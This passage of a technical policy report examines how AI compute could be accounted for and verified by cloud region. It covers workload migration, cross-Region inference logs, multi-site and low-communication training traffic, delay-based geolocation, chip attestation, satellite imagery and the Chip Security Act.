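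AI jobs joined this arrangement more recently. Google's *How we're making data centers more flexible to benefit power grids*, from August 2025, reports that the company reduced the power use of machine-learning work during three grid events in 2024 for a utility in Omaha, then signed similar contracts with two more utilities. Terrell (2026) reports in *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* that Google had 1 gigawatt of such capacity under contract in the United States by March 2026.

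Terrell writes that Google can "limit or shift" part of its machine-learning work, which could mean running it later. Google's *Powering our data centers* mentions moving work to other times and locations, but this refers to flexible work in general. So Google has the contracts and software to move AI jobs between regions when a utility asks, but it hasn't published how many it moves. The 1 gigawatt is what Google has agreed it could cut, and the actual cuts may be much smaller.

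When Google contracts with a utility to cut power use on request, the utility can check from outside whether a cut followed, because it knows when it asked and can read its own meter. But the meter doesn't show whether Google delayed the work or moved it to another state.

### Requests that the provider sends elsewhere

Customers can also use an AI model without renting a machine, by sending requests to a model that the provider runs. Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference. Each request is short and has no checkpoint to move, so the provider can easily send it to another region. Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for using AI models, offers this as cross-Region inference. This counts as remote use in the accounts because a request that enters one region uses chips in another.

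Amazon Bedrock customers set how far a request may travel by choosing an "inference profile". A geographic profile keeps processing inside an area such as the US, the EU or Asia-Pacific (AWS, *Geographic cross-Region inference*). A global profile allows a request to go to any commercial region that supports the model. AWS extended this option to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in September 2025 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4*, 2025). Microsoft and Google also offer global endpoints, which leave the choice of region to the provider.

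Even the geographic profiles are of limited help to an agreement between states. The EU has 27 members and Asia-Pacific includes strategic rivals, so a request can cross a national border and stay inside its permitted area.

A company can restrict its own staff further. AWS lets an administrator allow only particular profiles, and organization-wide rules can control the use of global routing. Turning off individual regions has limited effect, because AWS may send requests to regions that the customer has never switched on.

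An AWS bill doesn't show where the work happened, because AWS charges the price of the region to which the customer sends the request. If a German company sends a million requests to the Frankfurt region in a month and AWS processes 300,000 of them in Stockholm, the company pays the Frankfurt price for all one million. An inspector who estimated chip-hours from prices or invoices would assign too many to Germany and too few to Sweden.

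AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, is more helpful because its inferenceRegion field names the region that processed each request. Customers can read this log, so they have a record of each move between regions that usually only the provider would have. AWS writes the entries, so they aren't an independent measurement, but once a customer has saved a copy, AWS can't change the entries unnoticed.

AWS's request log is organized for customers, which makes it hard for an inspector to use. AWS files each entry in the region where the request started, so an inspector accounting for the chips in Stockholm would need the logs of customers in Frankfurt, Dublin and every other region that sends work there. By default, AWS shows customers only the past 90 days of entries. If an inspector asks ten days after a 90-day reporting period ends, the first ten days are gone unless the customer chose to store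 entries for longer.

### What one move leaves behind

Suppose a training run on 20,000 chips has to stop in one region and continue in another, and its checkpoint is 10 terabytes. Microsoft's model with 8 billion parameters needed about 20 bytes of chip memory per parameter in its checkpoint. At that rate, 10 terabytes is enough for a model with 500 billion. If the link between the regions carries 1 terabit per second, the copy takes

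$$\frac{10 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes} \times 8\ \text{bits per byte}}{10^{12}\ \text{bits per second}} = 80\ \text{seconds}$$

That assumes the whole link is available and that the storage at both ends can keep up. At a tenth of the speed, the copy would take about 13 minutes. At the pace of Microsoft's 2022 test, which included both an upload and a download, it would take about an hour and a half, although a large job has more servers to share the copying.

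Restarting can take longer than copying. Meta needed ten minutes or more to set up its largest language-model jobs. If the chips stand idle for ten minutes plus the 80 seconds of copying, the run loses about 3,800 of its 14.4 million chip-hours in a month, which would be easy to miss in a monthly account.

The training data could be a bigger obstacle. Zhao, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Data Storage and Ingestion for Large-Scale Deep Recommendation Model Training*, report that the datasets for Meta's recommendation models are petabytes in size. Sending one petabyte over the same link would take more than two hours. A provider that has already copied the data to the destination region, as Meta does every day, only has to send the checkpoint when the job moves.

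Drawing on Meta's and Microsoft's designs, the table below lists the records such a move is likely to leave.

| Record | What it could show | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Global job queue | The job's owner, priority and waiting time | Provider |
| Regional scheduler and cluster manager databases | Which machines the job had before and after the move | Provider |
| Checkpoint in storage | The job's saved state and when it was saved | Provider |
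| Data-copying service | Which datasets went to the new region, and when | Provider |
| Traffic between regions | A burst of 10 terabytes | Provider, and perhaps a telecoms company that leases it the line |
| Usage bill | Chip time the customer paid for | Provider and customer |
| Electricity meters | A fall in one region and a rise in the other | Provider and utilities |

Outside parties may hold part of the last three, but each has a weakness. Tetris alone moves hundreds of petabytes between Meta's regions every day. If it moves 200 petabytes, a 10-terabyte checkpoint is one part in 20,000 of that traffic. If the provider already keeps backup checkpoints in the second region, there may be no burst of traffic at all. A usage bill need not name a region, and Meta has no outside customer to bill.

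When a job moves between regions, the power meters at both data centers may show little change. A job often leaves because a more important one needs its chips, so those chips are busy again within minutes. In the new region, the job may take over chips from a less important one.

That leaves the provider's own databases, which contain nearly everything a verifier would want to know. The source region's database shows that a job stopped, and the destination's shows that one started. To match the two, a verifier needs a job number that stays the same across regions, which a single global queue like Meta's could supply. Choudhury et al. and Shukla et al. describe these databases as working parts of a scheduler but don't say how long the companies keep old entries. An agreement that relied on the databases would have to set a retention period and include a way to tell whether the provider had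 altered entries during it.

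## Training runs that span buildings and regions

When Choudhury and colleagues described Meta's scheduler in 2024, it kept each job inside one region, so that region's register could have covered the whole run. Since then, the largest training runs have outgrown single buildings, and cloud companies have started building networks to run one job in several states at once. Only data crosses the regions' boundaries during such a job, and the amount depends mostly on how engineers divide the work.

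### Two ways to divide a run

A training run repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, the chips process a batch of text, measure the error in the model's predictions and adjust its parameters slightly. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, explains that a large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so engineers have to divide it among many chips that advance in lockstep.

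With data parallelism, every group of chips has a full copy of the model and works on a different share of the batch. At the end of each step, the groups average their proposed adjustments, or gradients, so that all the copies stay identical. Each parameter has one gradient, so traffic grows with the size of the model but not the size of the batch.

Pipeline parallelism splits a model's layers among groups of chips called stages. Each stage passes its intermediate results, or activations, to the stage that holds the next layers, and gradients then travel back the same way. To keep every stage busy, engineers divide the batch into small portions called microbatches. Each microbatch crosses every boundary between stages twice, once as activations and once as gradients. Traffic therefore grows with the amount of text, and adding parameters inside a stage doesn't increase it.

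Large runs combine the two and also split individual layers, which requires very fast links. The important choice for a region's account is which kind of split engineers use across the slow link between sites.

### What Meta found between buildings

Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs in several, according to *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) puts the Llama 3 cluster at 24,000 GPUs, so even for the smaller run, an inspector who counted the whole cluster would have overstated the number of GPUs used by half.

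In the 100,000-GPU jobs, Meta places data parallelism between buildings, pipeline parallelism between sections of a building, and the finer divisions inside a section, so only 11.3 percent of the traffic goes between buildings. Ninety-nine percent of messages arrive within 40 microseconds inside a building and within 85 between buildings. Light covers about 17 km of fiber in 85 microseconds, so nearly all of the traffic between buildings must have gone between buildings less than 17 km apart. The jobs therefore probably stayed inside one region. Accounting by region would have kept each job whole, but accounting by building, and perhaps by zone, would have split it.

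Li and colleagues don't expect this to last. They write that next-generation models will need millions of GPUs, and that power supplies can't support hundreds of thousands of synchronized GPUs in one place. Meta may have to join regions more than 200 km apart.

To prepare for training across sites, Meta built a testbed from several clusters of Nvidia H100 GPUs, with spools of up to 500 km of fiber to imitate distance. The engineers also varied the oversubscription ratio, which compares the capacity of the links between sites with how much data the chips could send. At 1:8, the chips could send eight times as much data as the links could carry. Meta started with 48 links between two clusters, a ratio of 1:1.33, then reduced them to 16, 8 and 4 links to reach 1:4, 1:8 and 1:16.

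The better division depended on the model. The engineers tested a conventional model with 17 billion parameters on a separate cluster of 64 GPUs with the same kinds of bottleneck. Up to a ratio of 1:4, the choice of which division crossed the slow link made little difference. At 1:16, data parallelism was 28 percent faster. When the engineers cut the batch size by more than half, pipeline parallelism was faster because fewer microbatches had to cross the link.

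The result was the opposite for a mixture-of-experts model, which has many specialized blocks, called experts, and uses only some of them for each piece of text. At 1:16 with 128 experts, pipeline parallelism was 49 percent faster on 128 GPUs of the testbed. Each additional expert adds parameters and therefore gradients, while the activations that a pipeline sends stay the same size.

The effect of distance depended on how reliable the network was. In simulations of the 100,000-GPU job, Li and colleagues raised the delay on the links between buildings from 50 to 1,000 microseconds, about what 200 km of fiber adds. Each step took 7 percent longer with data parallelism between the sites and 10 percent longer with pipeline parallelism. With a network that lost 0.02 percent of its packets, the same increase in delay made steps 30 and 93 percent longer, respectively. This matters in practice because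 packet loss between Meta's regions is more than 20 times as high as inside its buildings. Other setups did worse, including a simulated mixture-of-experts model that synchronized groups of 1,024 GPUs and slowed sharply at 1,000 microseconds.

A company that needed the chips could accept a 7 percent penalty, and probably 30 percent. It could also reduce the penalty by changing how it divides the model across the network. ScaleAcross Explorer is a program that searches for the fastest way to divide a given model over a given network. It made small test jobs up to 65 percent faster than Meta's production settings, although the gain in the 100,000-GPU simulations was 1 to 8 percent. The fastest division can change when the links change, so traffic between two sites can change greatly even with the same chips and model.

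### What a cloud customer would pay

Public cloud customers have also had reason to spread a job over regions because they can't get enough GPUs in one. For *ML Training with Cloud GPU Shortages* (2024), Strati, Elvinger and colleagues asked Google Cloud for eight A100 GPUs in each of three zones every two hours for a day and got only a small fraction. They then measured what it would cost to combine GPUs from different places. The table gives their results for pairs of machines with one GPU each, at February 2024 prices.

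| Location of the two machines | Bandwidth | Delay | Price per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same zone, US | 11.6 Gbit/s | Under 1 ms | Free |
| Different zones, same US region | 11.4 Gbit/s | 0.9 ms | $0.01 |
| Different US regions | 5.0 Gbit/s | 31 ms | $0.02 |
| US and Europe | 1.4 Gbit/s | 102 ms | $0.05 |

Zone boundaries hardly matter for training runs. Bandwidth between zones is almost the same as within a zone, and moving data between them costs a cent per gigabyte. Customers who couldn't get enough GPUs in one zone were always better off using two zones than training on half or three quarters of the GPUs they wanted. It would therefore be unreliable to assume that a run stays within one zone, even when the job is designed by an ordinary customer without a private network.

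Crossing between regions cost more. Strati and colleagues estimated the speed of data parallelism on 32 GPUs with a simulator whose estimates came within 10 percent of real runs. Spreading the job over several US regions worked well for two image models but not for a third, and spreading it across the Atlantic worked poorly for all three. A language model with 30 billion parameters, split into a pipeline across 25 GPUs, ran at nearly the same speed wherever its stages ran. Data transfer charges raised its cost by 25 percent across regions and 42 percent across continents.

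*Performance of Small Language Model Pretraining on FABRIC* (2026) reports the same weakness of data parallelism on an American research network, where training across two sites slowed as the delay between them grew. Because of this weakness, Strati and colleagues recommended keeping data parallelism inside one region and splitting the pipeline at the region's boundary. Meta's later results show that this advice doesn't hold for every model, since a pipeline with many microbatches can send more data than exchanging gradients would.

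### Linking distant sites

Microsoft has made the strongest public claims about runs that cross state lines. In November 2025 it announced that its new Fairwater data center in Atlanta had a dedicated network link to another Fairwater site in Wisconsin. The two sites are about 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. That is more than twice the length of the longest fiber on Meta's testbed, and a signal in fiber needs at least 5.6 milliseconds to cover it.

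In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Alistair Speirs, a general manager for Azure infrastructure, describes "a network of sites" supporting one training job. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, says companies need to train across multiple regions because one site can't supply enough land and power. Microsoft put 120,000 miles of dedicated fiber into the network, some new and some bought years earlier. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says customers can choose which of their traffic stays within a site and which crosses between sites.

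These descriptions are of the network's intended use. Microsoft hasn't named a model that it or a customer trained in Wisconsin and Atlanta at the same time, or published the speed of such a run. Still, companies rarely lay that much fiber without intending to use it, and anyone writing an agreement now would have to assume that such runs will happen.

Google has confirmed that it trains across data centers but has not said how far apart they are. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), its report on that family of models, describes synchronous data parallelism over several groups of 8,960 chips in multiple data centers. The chips spent 93.4 percent of the run computing, so the links can't have delayed them much. The data centers could be next to each other or in different states, and a verifier would treat the two cases very differently. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator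 AI clusters past single data centers* (2026) reports that Google's newer network, Virgo, is meant to make a whole campus work as one system. A campus would normally fit inside one region.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* mentions only that the company trained the model on "Microsoft Azure AI supercomputers". The plural suggests more than one supercomputer, but a reader can't tell whether they were in one region or several.

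### Training that rarely synchronizes

In all of these designs, the sites still exchange data at every step. A line of research that began with a method called DiLoCo, for Distributed Low-Communication training, removes most of those exchanges. Each site, or learner, has its own copy of the model and trains it alone for a number of steps, *H*. Only then do the learners compare results. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, a paper from Google, base the comparison on the learners' average change, which is in essence

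$$\Delta=\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2+\dots+\theta_M}{M}-\theta_{\text{shared}}$$

where $M$ is the number of learners, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_M$ are the parameters that each learner has now, and $\theta_{\text{shared}}$ is the set they all had after the last exchange. Every learner returns to the old shared parameters, moves them in the direction of the average change and carries on from there. If *H* is 100, the learners send about a hundredth of the data that data parallelism would need.

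The original DiLoCo still sends that data in one burst. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, splits the model into fragments and exchanges them one at a time, which spreads the same traffic evenly over time. Google's 2026 version, Decoupled DiLoCo, also lets learners train without waiting for one another. A separate program running on CPUs collects fragments from whichever learners are ready, combines them and sends the result back while all the learners keep training. If a site fails, the others continue without it, and it can rejoin later.

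Google trained a model with 12 billion parameters using eight learners, one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two on the Great Plains. Training ran about as fast as it did with all eight in one data center. Conventional data parallelism over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower, although Douillard and colleagues call that comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning such a run would reserve more bandwidth. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a post on the same work, gives the bandwidth between the four US regions as 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can usually supply.

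The evidence is mixed on whether these methods produce worse models. In Google's tests, models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for data parallelism. But those models had at most 9 billion parameters, and the experiments ran on about a thousand real chips. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, tested their own variant on a small model, and by Google's account it did worse than data parallelism.

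In a more recent test, Palanciyan, van Osch and colleagues (*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC*, 2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model across supercomputers in the Netherlands, Finland and the United States, up to 7,400 km apart. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, was 34.7, substantially worse than the 28.2 of a model trained in one place. But in one 24-hour run, the system did not lose or repeat any training data, even though sites dropped out four times.

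*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on governance, cites a study by Charles and colleagues that found that low-communication training methods work better as models grow and sometimes outperform data parallelism. *DiLoCoX* (2025) extends the approach to models with more than 100 billion parameters on clusters with slow connections. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) replaces the exact exchange among all the learners with an approximate one, so that a failed exchange does less harm. No large AI company has named a frontier model that it trained this way. But a company that wanted to hide a run might accept a somewhat worse model, so verifiers have reason to take these methods seriously even before they match data parallelism.

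### How much traffic a run leaves at the boundary

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters and a company trains it in two regions, with half the chips in each. At 2 bytes per parameter, a full set of gradients is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. If a step takes 30 seconds and the regions exchange gradients at every step, each region sends

$$\frac{16 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bits}}{30\ \text{s}} \approx 0.5\ \text{terabits per second}$$

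around the clock. If they exchange only once in a hundred steps, the average falls to about 5 gigabits per second. That is about what Strati and colleagues measured between two single-GPU machines in different US regions.

Each site sends more data as the number of sites grows. When $N$ sites pass gradients around in a ring, each one sends $2(N-1)/N$ times the size of the full gradient set. For a 2-terabyte set, that is 2 terabytes with two sites and 3.5 terabytes with eight.

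When a pipeline is split between two regions, the traffic depends on the size of the activations and the number of tokens, or word fragments, in each step. If the activations for each token are 16,000 numbers of 2 bytes each and a step covers 20 million tokens, each region sends 0.64 terabytes per step, or about 0.17 terabits per second. In Meta's schedule, the last pipeline stage passes work back to the first, and each extra loop adds two more crossings in each direction. One extra loop would raise the total to 1.9 terabytes, about the same as data parallelism.

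Engineers can also send less data by using fewer bits per value. Google compressed the updates of a model with 2 billion parameters from 16 bits per value to 4, which raised the model's error by only 0.09 percent. Going down to 2 bits raised it by 32 percent. The table compares these choices for the two regions.

| Design of the run | Each region sends | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, exchange at every step | 2 TB every 30 seconds | 0.53 Tbit/s |
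| Pipeline with one cut at the boundary | 0.64 TB every 30 seconds | 0.17 Tbit/s |
| Exchange every 100 steps | 2 TB every 50 minutes | 5.3 Gbit/s |
| Exchange every 100 steps, 4 bits per value | 0.5 TB every 50 minutes | 1.3 Gbit/s |

All four rows have the same chips, model and amount of training, but the traffic differs by a factor of 400. The largest of these flows would be hard to overlook on a link that carried little else. But if Meta's data-copying program moves 200 petabytes between regions a day, as in the earlier example, the run that exchanges data at every step would add 3 percent to that traffic in each direction, and the run that exchanges data every hundred steps would add 0.03 percent.

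A region that exchanges data once every 100 steps and sends everything during one step produces about half a terabit per second for 30 seconds, then nothing for more than 49 minutes. That regular pulse could reveal the training run. If the engineers divide the model into 100 fragments and send one per step, as in Streaming DiLoCo, the traffic becomes a steady 5.3 gigabits per second.

A customer who rented the chips from a public cloud would also have a record of the traffic, because the provider charges for it. At Google Cloud's 2024 price of 2 cents per gigabyte between US regions, sending 2 terabytes cost $40. Over 30 days, the charge for each region's traffic would be about $3.5 million if the regions exchanged data at every step and about $35,000 if they did so every hundred steps.

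Low-communication training also makes it easier to combine small amounts of unexplained computing. In the earlier example, eight regions each have 0.7 million unexplained chip-hours, equal to about 970 chips running all month. Each region's chips could act as one learner, for a total of eight, the same number as in Google's test across the United States. The learners would need only a few gigabits per second between them.

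The number of chips in such a run can change during training. Another Google experiment started with four learners and at times had as many as 16, using computing capacity that was available only part of the time. It finished in 62 percent of the time it would have taken with four. An inspector who counted the chips on one day could therefore find a quarter of the number used the night before.

Decoupled DiLoCo does produce one record that would help a verifier. The program that combines the fragments logs which learners contributed to each exchange, how many tokens each had processed, and when sites failed and rejoined. Google's engineers keep this log so that they can replay a run exactly. It would show every site that took part in a spanning job, including any site whose own register omitted the job. But the company running the job writes the log, and a verifier who hasn't already discovered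 the run wouldn't know to ask for it.

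## What can be measured about regions from outside

Since at least 2009, customers and academics have been working out what is inside cloud regions without the providers' help, by comparing data from different accounts, timing network signals and, more recently, studying satellite images and building permits. These methods can often show which country a machine is in, and find most very large data centers. They are much worse at linking a building to the name of a region or zone.

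### Matching zones between accounts

AWS shuffled zone names between accounts and for years gave customers no way to match them, so customers learned little from each other's reports that us-east-1a was down. Alestic's *Matching EC2 Availability Zones Across AWS Accounts*, a 2009 blog post updated until 2014, describes a workaround. Customers could list the prepaid offers in each zone, called reserved instances, and each offer had an ID. The same IDs appeared in different accounts under different zone names, so an ID seemed to belong to the physical zone.

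The post lists the same 22 offer IDs, spread over nine regions, for two accounts, "Blue" and "Red". Eleven of the IDs have the same zone name in both accounts and eleven have different names. For example, Blue's us-east-1a seems to be Red's us-east-1b. The post calls this a theory and warns that AWS sometimes changed the IDs for no stated reason and could break the method at any time. Customers no longer need the method, since AWS now publishes AZ IDs. Neither the old offer IDs nor the AZ IDs identify buildings.

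Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009), in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, mapped AWS's only US region at the time from the network addresses of rented machines. The region had three zones and offered five types of machine. The team rented 20 machines of each type in each zone, 300 in all, and found that each zone had its own ranges of addresses. Thirty-nine hours after shutting those machines down, they used a second account to rent 100 machines in one zone, and 55 of these had addresses that AWS had earlier given to the first account.

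Using data from 4,499 machines, the team assigned a zone to 746 of 869 address blocks (86 percent) and had no samples from the other 123. They inferred the map from address patterns and had no AWS records to check it against, but in later experiments they found no reason to doubt that zones used separate equipment.

In *Next Stop, the Cloud*, He, Fisher and colleagues (2013) found that 40,333 of the million most popular websites used AWS or Microsoft's cloud. To estimate how many zones a site used, they took a short delay between two machines, or addresses in the same large block, as a sign that the machines were in the same zone. They estimated that 33.2 percent of the subdomains studied used one zone, 44.5 percent used two and 22.3 percent used three or more. These figures are probably rough, because the delay method covered many more machines than the address method but was less accurate.

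Address maps like these would be of limited use for counting AI chips. Ristenpart and colleagues mapped machines that anyone could rent, and He and colleagues mapped public websites. A cluster of 20,000 chips training a model usually has no website, and outsiders can't rent space in it. Providers can also reassign addresses without moving machines, which would make a map out of date.

### Distance from delay

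Physics gives a verifier something the provider can't relabel, because no signal travels through fiber faster than about 200 km per millisecond. If a verifier's server (a "landmark" at a known place) sends a message to a machine and gets a reply after $t$ milliseconds, the signal has gone there and back in that time, so the machine's distance $d$ is at most

$$d \le \frac{200\ \text{km per ms} \times t}{2} = 100\,t\ \text{km}$$

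If a landmark, a computer at a known location, gets a reply from a machine in 1 millisecond, the machine is within 100 km of it. Suppose a provider says a machine is in Frankfurt, and a landmark there gets a reply in 2 milliseconds. The machine must be within 200 km of the landmark. It can't be in Virginia, about 6,500 km away, because a round trip there takes at least 65 milliseconds.

A measured delay gives only a maximum distance, because a slow reply may come from a distant machine or from a near one whose traffic took a long route. *CloudCast* (Rotman, Cidon and colleagues, 2022) collected delays for almost a year from 59 measuring programs in public cloud regions. It found that sending traffic through a third location could cut the delay by 30 to 70 percent on 53 to 70 percent of the links between different companies' clouds. If the direct route takes 100 milliseconds and a detour takes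 60, the direct measurement gives a maximum of 10,000 km, although the machine is at most 6,000 km away. Measuring from more landmarks narrows the possible location, because the machine must be inside every landmark's circle.

Two zones in the same region are much harder to tell apart. AWS and Microsoft place a region's zones within about 100 km of one another, so a 1-millisecond circle around a landmark in the middle could contain all of them. *A First Look at 5G Core Deployments on Public Cloud* (2023) gives average delays from two small AWS sites in New York to the six zones of one region. Delays from the first site ranged from 7.94 to 8.60 milliseconds, which means the fastest zone was at most 794 km away and the slowest at most 860 km. Delays from the second ranged from 14.1 to 14.9 milliseconds. Zone c was fastest from the first site and zone b from the second. Differences this small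 probably depend more on network routes than on where the zones are.

Customers can take more precise measurements from inside the zones. *Cloudy Forecast* (2023) reports six hours of signal timings between machines rented in several zones of AWS, Microsoft and Google. Some pairs of zones were clearly closer than others. In one case where the pattern was hard to see on a graph, the average delays still differed by 40 microseconds, equal to about 4 km of fiber in each direction. A verifier could in principle repeat such measurements every month and ask questions if a zone suddenly seemed farther from its neighbors. Some alarms would be false, though, since in a separate test within one zone's network, a single machine made delays rise gradually. The measurements also give only the distances between zones, not their addresses.

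Response times can also fail to show which country a machine is in. Google's Netherlands region is at Eemshaven, on the coast a short distance from Germany. A machine that answers a landmark there in 1 millisecond could be in either country. An agreement between states would need landmarks on both sides of such a border, and some replies would still be ambiguous.

### The machine that answers

Delay can locate only the machine that replies, and a job may run somewhere else. As described earlier, a request that a German company sends to Amazon Bedrock in Frankfurt may run on chips in Stockholm. Timing the service's Frankfurt network address from a landmark would correctly locate the machine that received the request, but not the chips.

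The total response time wouldn't reveal the detour to Stockholm either. The cities are about 1,200 km apart, so the detour adds at least 12 milliseconds, while a long answer from an AI model can take many seconds. A training run is even harder to locate because it doesn't respond to outside requests, and one that spans four regions has no single location.

Researchers have worked on the related problem of how cloud storage customers can find out where their files are. *Do You Know Where Your Cloud Files Are?* (Benson, Dowsley and Shacham, 2011) examines how a customer could check that a provider keeps copies in different places. *Geolocation of Data in the Cloud* (Gondree and Peterson, 2013) combines delay measurements with proof that the provider has the data. The basic idea is to ask for randomly chosen pieces of a file and time the answers. If the right pieces arrive within 5 milliseconds,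 there must be a copy of them within 500 km of whoever asked for them.

This proves that a copy is nearby, but the provider may have others elsewhere. The evidence is even weaker for compute. Meta copies its training data to several regions in advance, so proving that a dataset was in Oregon would not show that Meta trained a model there.

### Chips that sign their replies

Modern AI chips can close part of this gap through attestation, in which a chip signs a message with its own secret key to prove its identity. If a landmark sends a fresh question and gets a signed answer in 3 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300 km of the landmark. This result applies to the chip itself, not to the machine in front of it.

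Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' built-in software would cost less than $1 million to develop and that a network of landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A basic version already works on Nvidia's H100. They rate the method as highly effective and suggest using it as a first check, followed by a video or on-site inspection if something looks wrong. Scher and Thiergart call location by delay "relatively low precision" and estimate it would take two to four years to develop. These ratings are compatible, because a method that is off by 200 km can still show that a chip hasn't left the country.

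The method can locate a chip only after someone has installed it and connected it to a network, so it can't find chips on a truck or in a warehouse. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that a determined operator could distort the measurements and that the landmarks need protection. They recommend a registry that records where each chip should be, and more landmarks near countries where the risk of smuggling is high.

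A cruder proposed check needs no network. An inspector picks serial numbers at random and asks the owner to send those chips to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Data centers already replace faulty chips, at a rate of about 0.45 percent a year in one group of 1,056 GPUs, so a few extra removals wouldn't be much of a burden. A chip that arrives on time was almost certainly in the country already. But an owner could meet the same deadline from any building in a region, and often from a neighboring region, so the check can indicate a chip's country but not its region.

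Nvidia has built software that estimates a chip's location from network delay. Customers can choose to install it, and it could indicate which country a chip is in, according to a Reuters report described in The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, it is about as accurate as estimating a computer's location from its internet address. That method often identifies the right country but is much less reliable for cities.

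The product is now called Fleet Intelligence, and Nvidia explains how it works in a technical post. The operator installs a small program on each server, which sends data on the chips' temperature, power use and faults to Nvidia's cloud service. Every day, or on request, the service checks signed evidence that each chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. The check works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Operators can view their chips by "compute zone", a group of servers that they enrolled as being in the same physical or cloud location. A compute zone need not match an availability zone, and it seems to be the operator's own grouping, not a measurement.

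Until recently, participation was voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in November 2026 that cloud companies in the region now had to enroll to become official Nvidia partners, but that Nvidia didn't automatically receive location data from every customer. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. These companies would use it to show the identity and location of their chips in audits by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites.

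Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about half a percent of the 20.2 million frontier chips counted by Epoch AI. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not give a timetable or the exact method for checking location in an audit. The new requirement doesn't cover the regions of AWS, Microsoft and Google, which are American companies and not neoclouds.

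### Location checks in US law

The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require location checks for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill unanimously in March 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the bill's options for these checks are facility inspections, company statements and signals from the chips.

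The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this, and Foster says the staff put nothing in writing. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, concluded in September that signals from chips were the cheapest of the three options. They are also the hardest to evade. The bill would help officials find diverted chips but wouldn't let anyone switch them off.

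By November 11, the Senate had put the bill in its version of the annual defense act (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval the bill needed agreed to include it in the final package (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress still has to pass the package, which it has done every year for half a century.

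Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said its aim was to "tell what country it goes to". Knowing the country would be useful for an agreement in which each state declared the chips on its territory, but less useful for accounts by region. Germany might declare 30,000 chips in one region and 20,000 in another, and if the two were close together, a delay check could confirm that all 50,000 were in Germany without showing how many were in each region. The bill also does not cover chips that stay in the United States, where many of the largest AI data centers are.

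### Buildings seen from above

The remaining outside evidence comes from images and public records. Epoch AI finds candidate sites through public sources and earlier research, then confirms the details with permits, company documents and satellite images. The resulting catalogue covers about 15 percent of the world's frontier AI chips.

Data centers are recognizable from outside by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how this equipment changes with a data center's size, measured in H100-equivalents (the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power).

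| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Does it stand out from above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Usually, because the building is small for such equipment |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | Rarely |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-meter container | No |

The 10 MW boundary relies mainly on one study, in which a satellite image classifier found every data center above that size and missed all four below it. According to a 2023 estimate, there were 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is a manageable list for a verifier, although it was probably an undercount. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that an owner could hide even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

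Verifiers can also use images to check a declaration. Suppose a provider declares 40,000 H100-class chips in a region, which would need about 40 MW. If the region's known buildings have cooling for only 20 MW, either the declaration is too high or the verifier's list is missing a building. But cooling for 100 MW wouldn't show that the provider had hidden chips, because ordinary servers need cooling as well.

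At best, a verifier can infer which named region a building belongs to. Koopmanschap and Barten discuss tracing chips to owners and finding the buildings that house them, but not linking those buildings to regions. To do that, a verifier would need company announcements. AWS's planned Maryland zone is a favorable case because its region and its reported data center park are both public. A new AWS building in that park would very probably be part of the Northern Virginia region.

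The same reasoning would fail for Alibaba Cloud's three Beijing regions, because a photograph of a building can't show which region it belongs to. Leased space is also difficult because several cloud companies may rent halls in the same building. Google also uses data centers for its own services, such as Search and YouTube, so even a building with a known owner may contain many chips that belong to no customer region.

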